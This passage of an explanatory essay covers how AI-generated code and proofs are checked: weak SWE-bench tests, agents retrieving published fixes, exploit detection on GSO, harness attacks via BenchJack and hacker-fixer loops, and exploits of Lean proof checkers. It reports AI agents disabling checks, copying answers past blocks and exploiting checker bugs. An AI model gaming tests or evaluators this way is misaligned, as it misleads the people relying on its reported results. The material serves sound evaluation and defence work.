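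One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy wrongly rejected a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 as having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the error, but SymPy then also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. GenProg's libtiff patches had similarly removed an overflow check.

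Yu and colleagues looked for weak tests more systematically. A language model wrote new tests for the code that each fix affects. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the developers' fix and added a test to reject each one that passed. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

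New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks required some detail of the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The number of known errors depends heavily on how thoroughly people look for them. An earlier system, *UTBoost* (2025), had found only 169 wrongly accepted patches on the same benchmark, partly by correcting the code that reads the test results.

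Most of these patches contain ordinary bugs, not exploits. The Django patches, for example, would still have passed if they had included the conversion. The SymPy patch is closer to an exploit because it passed by disabling the check that caused the complaint.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, requires larger code changes and covers several programming languages, and the best agent at the time solved only 45.9% of its tasks. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 of these tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

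### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The counts in the table were calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
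|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check extra behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

The flaws in the first two rows cause false rejections, so false rejections affect at least 75 of the 82 flawed problems. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The developers invented that name for their fix, and the description doesn't mention it. A correct patch that uses any other name fails before the tests begin. A task from SymPy comes from a pull request that resolved three issues. The description covers one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

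These flaws lower an agent's score, so it gains nothing from them. Some accounts, including *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), wrongly cite the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass. Weak tests make a problem easier to pass, so problems with weak tests were unlikely to be among the 138 that o3 kept failing. Because the audit covered only those 138, its 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362 problems. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the rest.

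False acceptances and false rejections do not cancel out, because they affect different problems and can favour different agents. The top agent lost 83 of its 394 passes under the tests by Yu and colleagues, and OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, but the similar counts are not evidence that the original score was about right.

Tests that require an unmentioned detail also reward a model for having seen the fix before. One Django task requires a new parameter named edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, each could reproduce fixes or exact details of the descriptions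 for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249 in a separate review. This audit did look for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers named such tests as the main fault more often than any other. The agent review named them as the main fault in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues found weak tests in a much larger share of the tasks they sampled, perhaps because running many real patches reveals gaps that a reader overlooks.

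### Fixes that an agent can look up

Every SWE-bench task has a published solution. The agent's copy of the project often included the full git history, which records every change to the code, even those made after the issue was reported. An agent could search this history for the fix and copy it. As in CheatBench's software category, better tests cannot detect the copying. Copied fixes therefore count toward the score, although the benchmark's users want to know whether the agent can write a fix itself.

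The model developer Poolside discovered during reinforcement learning that its model had been reading fixes in the git history. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that one training run's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have led the public ranking. Its scores on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way.

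After Poolside removed the later history, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When it blocked GitHub, they searched web archives and sites that distribute software packages. An instruction not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Cutting off the internet would stop it, but some tasks need downloads, and looking things up is a normal part of programming. Adams and colleagues also describe a case that is hard to classify, in which an agent working on a graphics task found a well-known program for a similar problem and used it as inspiration.

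This also happens outside software repair. NIST, the US standards agency, reports three instances in which GPT-5 used an answer it had found online to solve a task in Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges.

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, measured how much such lookups raise scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor that read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. Agents found it on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the git history in 9%. Cursor then reran the benchmark with the git history removed and internet access limited to installing packages. The table gives the scores for this benchmark and for SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with other programming languages.

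| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

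Open access changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 when it could look things up but lost to it otherwise.

Opus 4.8 apparently didn't need retrieval for about three quarters of the tasks it solved with a retrieved fix. If 63% of its successes used one, those successes contributed about 55 of its 87 points, yet its score fell by only 14 points when the sources were closed off. The model often retrieves fixes partly because that is easier than solving the task itself.

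Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it competes with other model developers and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result it had no commercial reason to publish. Cursor's copies of the tasks were made before SWE-bench's maintainers began removing the later history. Removing it does not stop agents from finding fixes through web searches, which were the more common source. Jain adds that agents tried to find the fix more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

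### Exploits on hard but solvable tasks

*ImpossibleBench* measured exploits by giving models tasks that no honest program could pass. GSO shows that models also use exploits on realistic tasks that can be solved honestly. In each of its more than 100 tasks, drawn from ten existing codebases, the agent has to make part of a program faster without changing its results. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of an expert developer's speedup, so every task has at least one known solution.

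Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, added an exploit detector to this benchmark. GPT-5 receives the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a description of what counts as gaming the benchmark. It judges the patch several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict. On average, the detector classed 30% of the models' attempts as exploits. The correctness tests caught some of these, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed the tests.

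The tests missed a bug in a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A data library can return rows much faster if they are consecutive, but confirming this takes time, so the patch checked only the first, middle and last row numbers. If a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, those three numbers are 0, 2 and 4, just as they would be for rows 0 to 4. The library then returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers, which almost never form this pattern. In another task, a Gemini model made a library faster by deleting the code that let users save certain objects to a file.

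Most of the exploits did not reach the required speedup. At the usual 95% threshold, between 1% and 5% of attempts were exploits that would have counted as successes. When Shetty and Jain subtracted these, o3 fell from second place to sixth. The rates depend on GPT-5's classifications. Shetty and Jain adjusted the detector after checking hundreds of these by hand, but the line between an exploit and a careless optimisation is not always clear, and the row-number shortcut could be either.

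### Near-full scores without solving the tasks

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used a program that attacked the harness to score about 100% on six of eight well-known agent benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh, GAIA, and 73% on the eighth, OSWorld. Buntz reports that the program solved none of the tasks.

Wang, Li and colleagues then automated the audit with a tool called BenchJack. A coding agent reads a benchmark's code, notes every point where the checker relies on something the agent being tested could influence, and builds an attack. The attack must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model in a real evaluation. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and listed 219 separate flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes.

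| Class of fault | Benchmarks where it was a main fault |
|---|---|
| The agent and the checker share an environment | Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE |
| The agent can reach the answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The checker executes something the agent supplied | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Submitted text can give orders to a language-model judge | none |
| The checker accepts text that matches only loosely | WebArena |
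| The scoring rule leaves out part of the task | MLE-Bench |
| The checker trusts results that the agent could have altered | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The agent has permissions it does not need | none |

SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same environment as the submitted patch and accepts the reported results. The harness restores the test files it tracks, but a patch can add other files that change what the test program reports. One such file made almost every task count as solved. The quality of the tests made no difference because the attack replaced their results.

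The audits prove that these checkers can be exploited, but not that companies or their models obtained published scores this way. The attacking program was built to cheat, and BenchJack could study each benchmark's code beforehand, which a model taking the test normally can't do. Evidence about published scores must come from the records of actual runs. Wang, Li and colleagues mention one such case. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had obtained about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the git history.

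Attackers that cannot read the checker succeed less often. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three models only the descriptions of 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 409 vulnerable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%, although both papers report 3,632 successful attacks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first paper counts 13 vulnerable tasks out of 89 and the second counts 47. The true share is therefore uncertain, but even the lower count is high for a widely used benchmark.

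### Repair by repeated attack

Blocking a known exploit does not make a checker safe. After Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent patch all ten benchmarks, almost none of the original attacks still worked. But BenchJack then found new attacks, and its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already kept the agent and the checker well separated. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. On benchmarks that run the agent and the checker in the same process, new attacks kept working, and the researchers concluded that these benchmarks need a redesign.

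A repair can also go too far. A checker that rejects everything is immune to exploits but useless. Zhong and colleagues therefore use three language-model agents in a loop:

1. A hacker tries to pass the checker without solving the task.
2. A fixer changes the checker so that it rejects the hacker's exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes.

The loop then repeats with the repaired checker. It ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The hacker may read the checker's code, which lets a weak model find faults it would probably miss otherwise. Fixers also share repairs between tasks that use the same harness.

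An experiment on the GPU benchmark KernelBench shows why the solver matters. To save time, the researchers replaced the solver with one stored reference solution for each task. After 13 rounds, no attack succeeded, but the checker also rejected every honest kernel that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had written. The fixer had blocked a standard way of loading custom kernels, which the reference solutions did not use. After the researchers had the fixer relax the two rules responsible, honest kernels passed 98% of the time for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the attacks still failed.

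On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with a language model as the solver, the loop reduced the success rate of new attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 39% to 17%. The success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, which was to repair a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference version. The test blocked fake solutions, but it also rejected honest ones that used a slightly different formula.

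### Whether a weaker model's repairs hold

A benchmark has to withstand models built after its repair. Both teams tested this by having weaker models repair the benchmarks and stronger ones attack the repaired versions. Gemini 3 Flash made the repairs in the June study by Zhong and colleagues. On KernelBench, these repairs reduced the success rate of new attacks from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers measured this on a single task, but all the tasks at that level share one checker.

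In October, Zeng and colleagues published a stricter version of the loop. It first moves the checker into a separate environment that receives only the files the task asks for. The fixer can then change the list of files as well as the checker. Before accepting a change, the system reviews it for weakened tests, reruns known honest solutions and has a new solver attempt the task without help. In one case, the repaired checker accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the file list omitted a file that the new solver's correct program needed. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer restored the file.

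Smaller versions of GPT-5.6 made the repairs, and three stronger models attacked the results. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded before and after the repairs. SETA is a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Attacks without the checker's code | Attacks with the checker's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
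| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

A weaker model's repairs therefore hold fairly well against a stronger attacker that cannot see the checker, and much less well against one that can. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern. Attacks by models that can see the checker matter in practice because the code of many benchmarks is public. Jain reports that one agent with internet access found a copy of SWE-bench that included the hidden tests. All these attackers had instructions to cheat, so the figures measure how well the checkers resist attack, not how often models cheat in ordinary use.

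Moving the checker to a separate environment cut the success rate of Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 30.1% when the model could not see the code. When it could see the code, separation made almost no difference, and 96.1% of its attacks still worked. Further repairs lowered this rate to 76.8% after two rounds and 63.1% after fifteen, so later rounds achieved less on average. Repeating the attack after each repair still worked better than collecting up to 15 exploits and making one repair under the same safeguards, which left the rate at 83.3%.

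The safeguards for honest solutions slightly reduced security. Without them, Opus 5's exploit success rate with the checker's code fell further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed instead of 91.2%. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits in their tasks.

Some tasks cannot be repaired this way. Zhong and colleagues describe one in which the agent must destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. The checker runs in a container that cannot inspect the underlying disk, so its result is the same whether the agent overwrote the file or simply deleted it. Because no change to the tests could distinguish the two, the benchmark's designers would have to give the checker access to the disk or drop the task.

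## Exact checks: multiplication schemes and machine-checked proofs

A search can try any number of candidates against a sound checker without finding an exploit, as long as the stated property is the right one and the checking program has no bugs. Matrix multiplication schemes have a sound check short enough to do by hand.

### Strassen's seven products

A 2 × 2 matrix is a grid of four numbers. Let the first matrix have a and b in its top row and c and d below, and let the second have e and f above g and h. Their product has four entries:

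- top left: ae + bg
- top right: af + bh
- bottom left: ce + dg
- bottom right: cf + dh

Calculating these directly takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a scheme that needs only seven:

- P₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- P₂ = (c + d)e
- P₃ = a(f − h)
- P₄ = d(g − e)
- P₅ = (a + b)h
- P₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- P₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The four entries are then P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇, P₃ + P₅, P₂ + P₄, and P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆. We can check the scheme by expanding the brackets and adding up the coefficients of each pair of letters, as the table shows for the top left entry.

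| | ae | ah | bg | bh | de | dg | dh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −P₅ | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P₇ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is ae + bg, as required. The other nine pairs, such as af, never appear in these products. For the top right entry, (af − ah) + (ah + bh) = af + bh, and the bottom row works the same way. In the full check, 8 of the 64 coefficients must be 1 and the other 56 must be 0. If they all match, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices, because the two sides are the same expression.

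Testing with numbers gives no such guarantee. Dropping P₇ saves another multiplication but changes the top left entry to ae + dg + dh − bh, which is still correct whenever b = d. If b = d in every test, the six-product scheme passes them all. The coefficient check rejects it because bg has the coefficient 0 instead of 1.

The comparison also has to be exact. Suppose a task asks for both ae and af + be, which takes three products. A scheme with only two can come very close:

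((a + δb)(e + δf) − ae) / δ = af + be + δbf.

If the entries lie between −1 and 1 and δ is 10⁻⁶, the error is at most 10⁻⁶, so a checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ accepts the scheme. A smaller δ would pass a checker with a smaller tolerance, much as AlphaEvolve's almost coincident corners did. An exact checker finds the coefficient δ where there should be a 0.

### Schemes from AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

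Strassen's scheme also works when the eight letters stand for matrices, because the expansion never swaps the order of two factors. Two 4 × 4 matrices can each be split into four 2 × 2 blocks, so multiplying them takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 in total. Eric's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a thread on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean, quotes Google DeepMind's account of later progress. DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications for arithmetic on just 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Its later system, AlphaEvolve, found one with 48 for complex numbers, where nobody had improved on 49 in 56 years.

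The same check works for both schemes. It now compares 4,096 coefficients, each a sum of 47 or 48 terms, which a computer can do almost instantly. The checker needs no information about how a system found its scheme, but it must use the arithmetic the scheme is meant for. In AlphaTensor's arithmetic, a coefficient of 2 counts as 0, so a scheme can be correct there and wrong for ordinary numbers. That is why the scheme with 47 multiplications had not settled the problem for complex numbers.

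A numerical search may return a coefficient such as 0.4999998. Rounding it to 1/2 gives an exact scheme, which then passes or fails an exact check. Passing proves that the scheme is correct, but not that it runs faster on a real chip, since it may need many more additions.

### Checking code that AlphaEvolve rewrote

Exact checks can be slow. *AI as a research partner* (2025), by Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, describes a case in which AlphaEvolve sped up the checker. The problem, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so researchers study how close to the best an efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to get. Earlier work showed that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the best value is also NP-hard. AlphaEvolve helped lower that figure to 98.7%.

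It did so by finding a better gadget, a small weighted network that translates part of a known hard problem into part of MAX-4-CUT. By an existing theorem, any valid gadget implies a result about networks of every size, so checking one finite object is enough to prove a general statement. Bérczi's ranking functions, in contrast, could pass 71 cases and fail on another.

The new gadget has 19 nodes, with some connections weighted up to 1,429 times as heavily as others. There are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to divide the nodes into four groups, so a brute-force check is too slow to repeat throughout a search. AlphaEvolve made the check 10,000 times faster, partly through branch and bound, which skips a set of cases when a calculation shows that none of them can matter.

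A mistake in that calculation could skip the one case that makes a gadget invalid. Nagda and colleagues therefore checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, so the theorem does not depend on the fast checker. The fast checker could still have wrongly rejected a better gadget, but then they would only have missed a stronger result.

AlphaEvolve also found special networks, called Ramanujan graphs, with unusually large cuts. They have up to 163 nodes, compared with 10 in earlier work. An exact check proves these graphs have the required properties. The conclusion that certain problems are hard on random networks also depends on a conjecture, which checking the graphs cannot confirm.

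### A construction for every prime

A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to make the set as small as possible. In the finite-field version, coordinates can be the remainders after division by a prime number. For the prime 3, the plane has nine points and four directions, and the smallest Kakeya set has seven points. A computer can check any one set exactly, but AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and showing that it works for every prime requires a proof.

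According to a passage quoted in the forum thread, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, an AI system that derived a proof and a formula for the size of the set. AlphaProof, another AI system, then turned the proof into one that Lean could check. The Lean proof covers the construction in three dimensions, and Georgiev and colleagues checked the four-dimensional one by hand. Eric Wieser explains in the thread that the Lean proof was meant to make sure the argument was correct, so nobody tidied it up for human readers.

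### What a Lean proof depends on

A Lean user writes a theorem in a formal language and then supplies a proof. Programs called tactics can help find the steps, and so can an AI model. However complicated these programs are, they must produce a complete proof in Lean's basic language. A much smaller program called the kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels) then checks that each step follows from the rules. Because of this check, nobody has to trust the tactics, as ammkrn explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4*.

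Four other things still need to be right:

- **The kernel** must apply the rules correctly.
- **The axioms**, which the proof assumes without proof, must be acceptable. Lean has three standard ones. One of them, for example, allows a proof to choose an element from any collection that is not empty.
- **The surrounding software** must pass the proof to the kernel and report the result correctly.
- **The formal statement** must mean what people intended.

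The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group and describes a series of increasingly strict checks.

| Check | Additional faults it can catch |
|---|---|
| Success marks in the editor | Unfinished steps in the theorem and honest bugs in tactics |
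| A list of the axioms used | Unfinished steps in earlier theorems and extra assumptions |
| Running the stored proof through the kernel again | Code that added a theorem without the kernel's approval |
| Comparison with a trusted statement | A changed statement and malicious code that runs while Lean builds the proof |

### Faults outside the kernel

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. Rute (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that at least three of its proofs relied on a bug in Lean 4.9.0. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, and two were for problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

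Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step and normally warns them that the proof is incomplete. The three proofs used a command that suggests a next step and inserts "sorry" in the meantime. When the proof also contained a certain type mismatch, Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, called this a lost error message rather than a soundness bug, because no other proof could use the false result. Lean's library of theorems is therefore protected, but a harness that counts any proof without an error message as correct would still accept these proofs.

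Another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) describes how the same DeepSeek model benefited from a mistake in the Lean version of a miniF2F problem, mathd_algebra_275. The model proved the statement by deriving a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. Such mistakes can arise because Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 1/4 can become 0. The true premise that 16 to the power 1/4 equals 2 would then become 16⁰ = 2, or 1 = 2. The kernel correctly accepts a proof from that premise, but the proof doesn't solve the intended problem. Thomas Zhu suggested in the discussion that the model may have learned to exploit such errors during reinforcement learning.

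An extra axiom can also let a false proof through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny fake proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as successful. The proof relied on a function that extracts part of a text. When used to extract one byte at an enormous position, the function returned an empty text under its logical definition, but the whole text when run as compiled code. The proof used both results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's theorem from that contradiction.

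Lean accepts the result of compiled code only through an additional axiom, so the list of axioms revealed the problem. By contrast, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a genuine proof that Claude completed in about eleven days using only the three standard axioms. The proof has 13 million lines, too many to read, but anyone can print its list of axioms.

### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

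In May 2025, a few days after the discussion of DeepSeek's proofs, Jason Rute proposed in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) a tool that would compare a submitted proof with a reference statement and list its axioms. Reservoir's *Comparator* documents a tool that now does this:

1. A trusted person writes the theorem in a challenge file, without a proof.
2. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what any hidden code can do.
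3. It checks that the theorem and all the definitions in its statement are the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel again, and optionally through nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

The false proof of Fermat's theorem would fail at step 4, but DeepSeek's proof of the faulty miniF2F problem would pass because the trusted file would contain the same mistake.

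The tool also has a weakness when part of the answer is left open. For example, a challenge may ask whether a conjecture is true by having the solver fill in an answer, meant to be "true" or "false", and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to it. The solver can fill in the conjecture itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, for any challenge of this type.

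### Two kernel bugs in July 2026

Even a kernel designed to be sound can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let malicious code make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the code ran in the same process as the kernel, which the comparison tool prevents.

A more serious case followed within days, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and otherwise tripling it and adding 1, eventually leads to 1 from any positive whole number. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the proof exploited an incomplete check in the kernel, and the comparison tool could not stop it. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the proof also exploited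 a different one there, so both programs accepted it.

Two independent checkers are therefore safest when a candidate cannot be tailored to pass both. An honest mistake will rarely get past both, but an attacker who can study the programs may find a proof that does. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the Lean team says it released a fix an hour after receiving a short version of the exploit. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, now includes the exploit among its tests and ranks checkers primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept.

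### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem gives n variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets them all. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that the time must grow exponentially. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the precise form: for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

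2^(cn) × (a power of the formula's length).

Hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, gives the running time of Anthropic's algorithm as 2 to a power of order

n × log log n / √(log n).

The factor after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any constant c.

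The algorithm counts a formula's solutions by spreading the calculation over K tables, where every pair of tables shares a string of bits. It uses a sum of simpler terms, some positive and some negative, in place of the requirement that shared strings match. The unwanted parts cancel exactly, as in Strassen's scheme. The algorithm then merges groups of tables and applies the same method to the result.

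Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables, K, and, in the version Majdoddin analyses, multiplies the exponent per shared bit by 1/√2. After j levels, log K is 2ʲ times as large and the exponent per bit is 1/√(2ʲ) times as large, so the saving grows only with the square root of log K. Ten levels reduce the exponent per bit by a factor of 32, but they increase the number of tables from 4 to 2²⁰⁴⁸.

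No benchmark could have confirmed this result. Majdoddin estimates that the original bound for general 3-SAT beats the best known algorithms only for formulas with more than 2^(2,200,000,000,000) variables, and an improved version only above 2^(8,600,000,000). The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so a timing test on any formula that fits in a computer would have shown the algorithm to be slower than existing ones.

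A proof checker can check the claim because it examines the argument about all sizes instead of running the algorithm. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI checked its proof in Lean the day after its model found it. Few specialists could have judged such a long and unfamiliar argument that quickly. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but the stronger one needs a separate check.

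People still have to read the formal statement, including its definition of running time. For instance, if the definition counted multiplying two numbers of any length as one step, some very hard problems would appear easy. Checking the definition takes far less work than following the whole proof.

### Trusting a proof before understanding it

Outcome verification means trusting a result because it passed a check, without understanding how anyone found it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* defends this approach for another AI result, arguing that anyone can check a Lean proof without taking the company's word for the mathematics. Henry Yuen had a similar reaction when an OpenAI model solved a problem that Yuen's work had left open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but expects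 to need time to digest it.

Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the reasoning, arguing in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the thought process is often worth more than the solution. Paturi adds that a company's announcement cannot replace assessment by the research community. The two are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis.

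No human mathematician had checked Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to calculate a quantity called the permanent, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The documentation also warns that Lean cannot show that the formal statements capture everything in the paper.

These objections are good reasons to read the statement and study the proof, but they don't show that anyone must understand every step before trusting the theorem. Researchers were using the 3-SAT result within weeks. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt many hardness results on the weaker hypothesis that no 3-SAT algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't contradict the hypothesis.

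*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) is more cautious, treating the refutation as a claim and working out what would follow if it were true. It finds no faster algorithm for several network problems, because the natural translation into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables. Substituting n log n for n in n/√(log n) gives roughly n√(log n), which is more than n, so the saving disappears.

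Understanding the proof can lead to stronger results than the theorem alone. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) first uses the 3-SAT algorithms to simulate machines that can follow many possible computations at once, then uses a stronger fact from the proof to get a faster simulation.

Majdoddin's analysis also proves that no algorithm in a class containing all the known constructions of Anthropic's type can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however well it is tuned. A practical algorithm would therefore need a different kind of construction. Claude models developed the proofs in this analysis under Majdoddin's direction.

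## How accurate a checker must be: the calculation

Lean proofs and exact coefficient checks can bring false acceptances close to zero, but test suites, numerical scores and language-model judges all make some. How much a passed check is worth then depends on three numbers:

- **p**, the share of candidates that are right, meaning that they solve the intended problem
- **t**, the true acceptance rate, which is the share of right candidates that the checker accepts
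- **f**, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts

### The share of accepted candidates that are right

Out of all candidates, a share tp are right and pass, and a share f(1 − p) are wrong and pass. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

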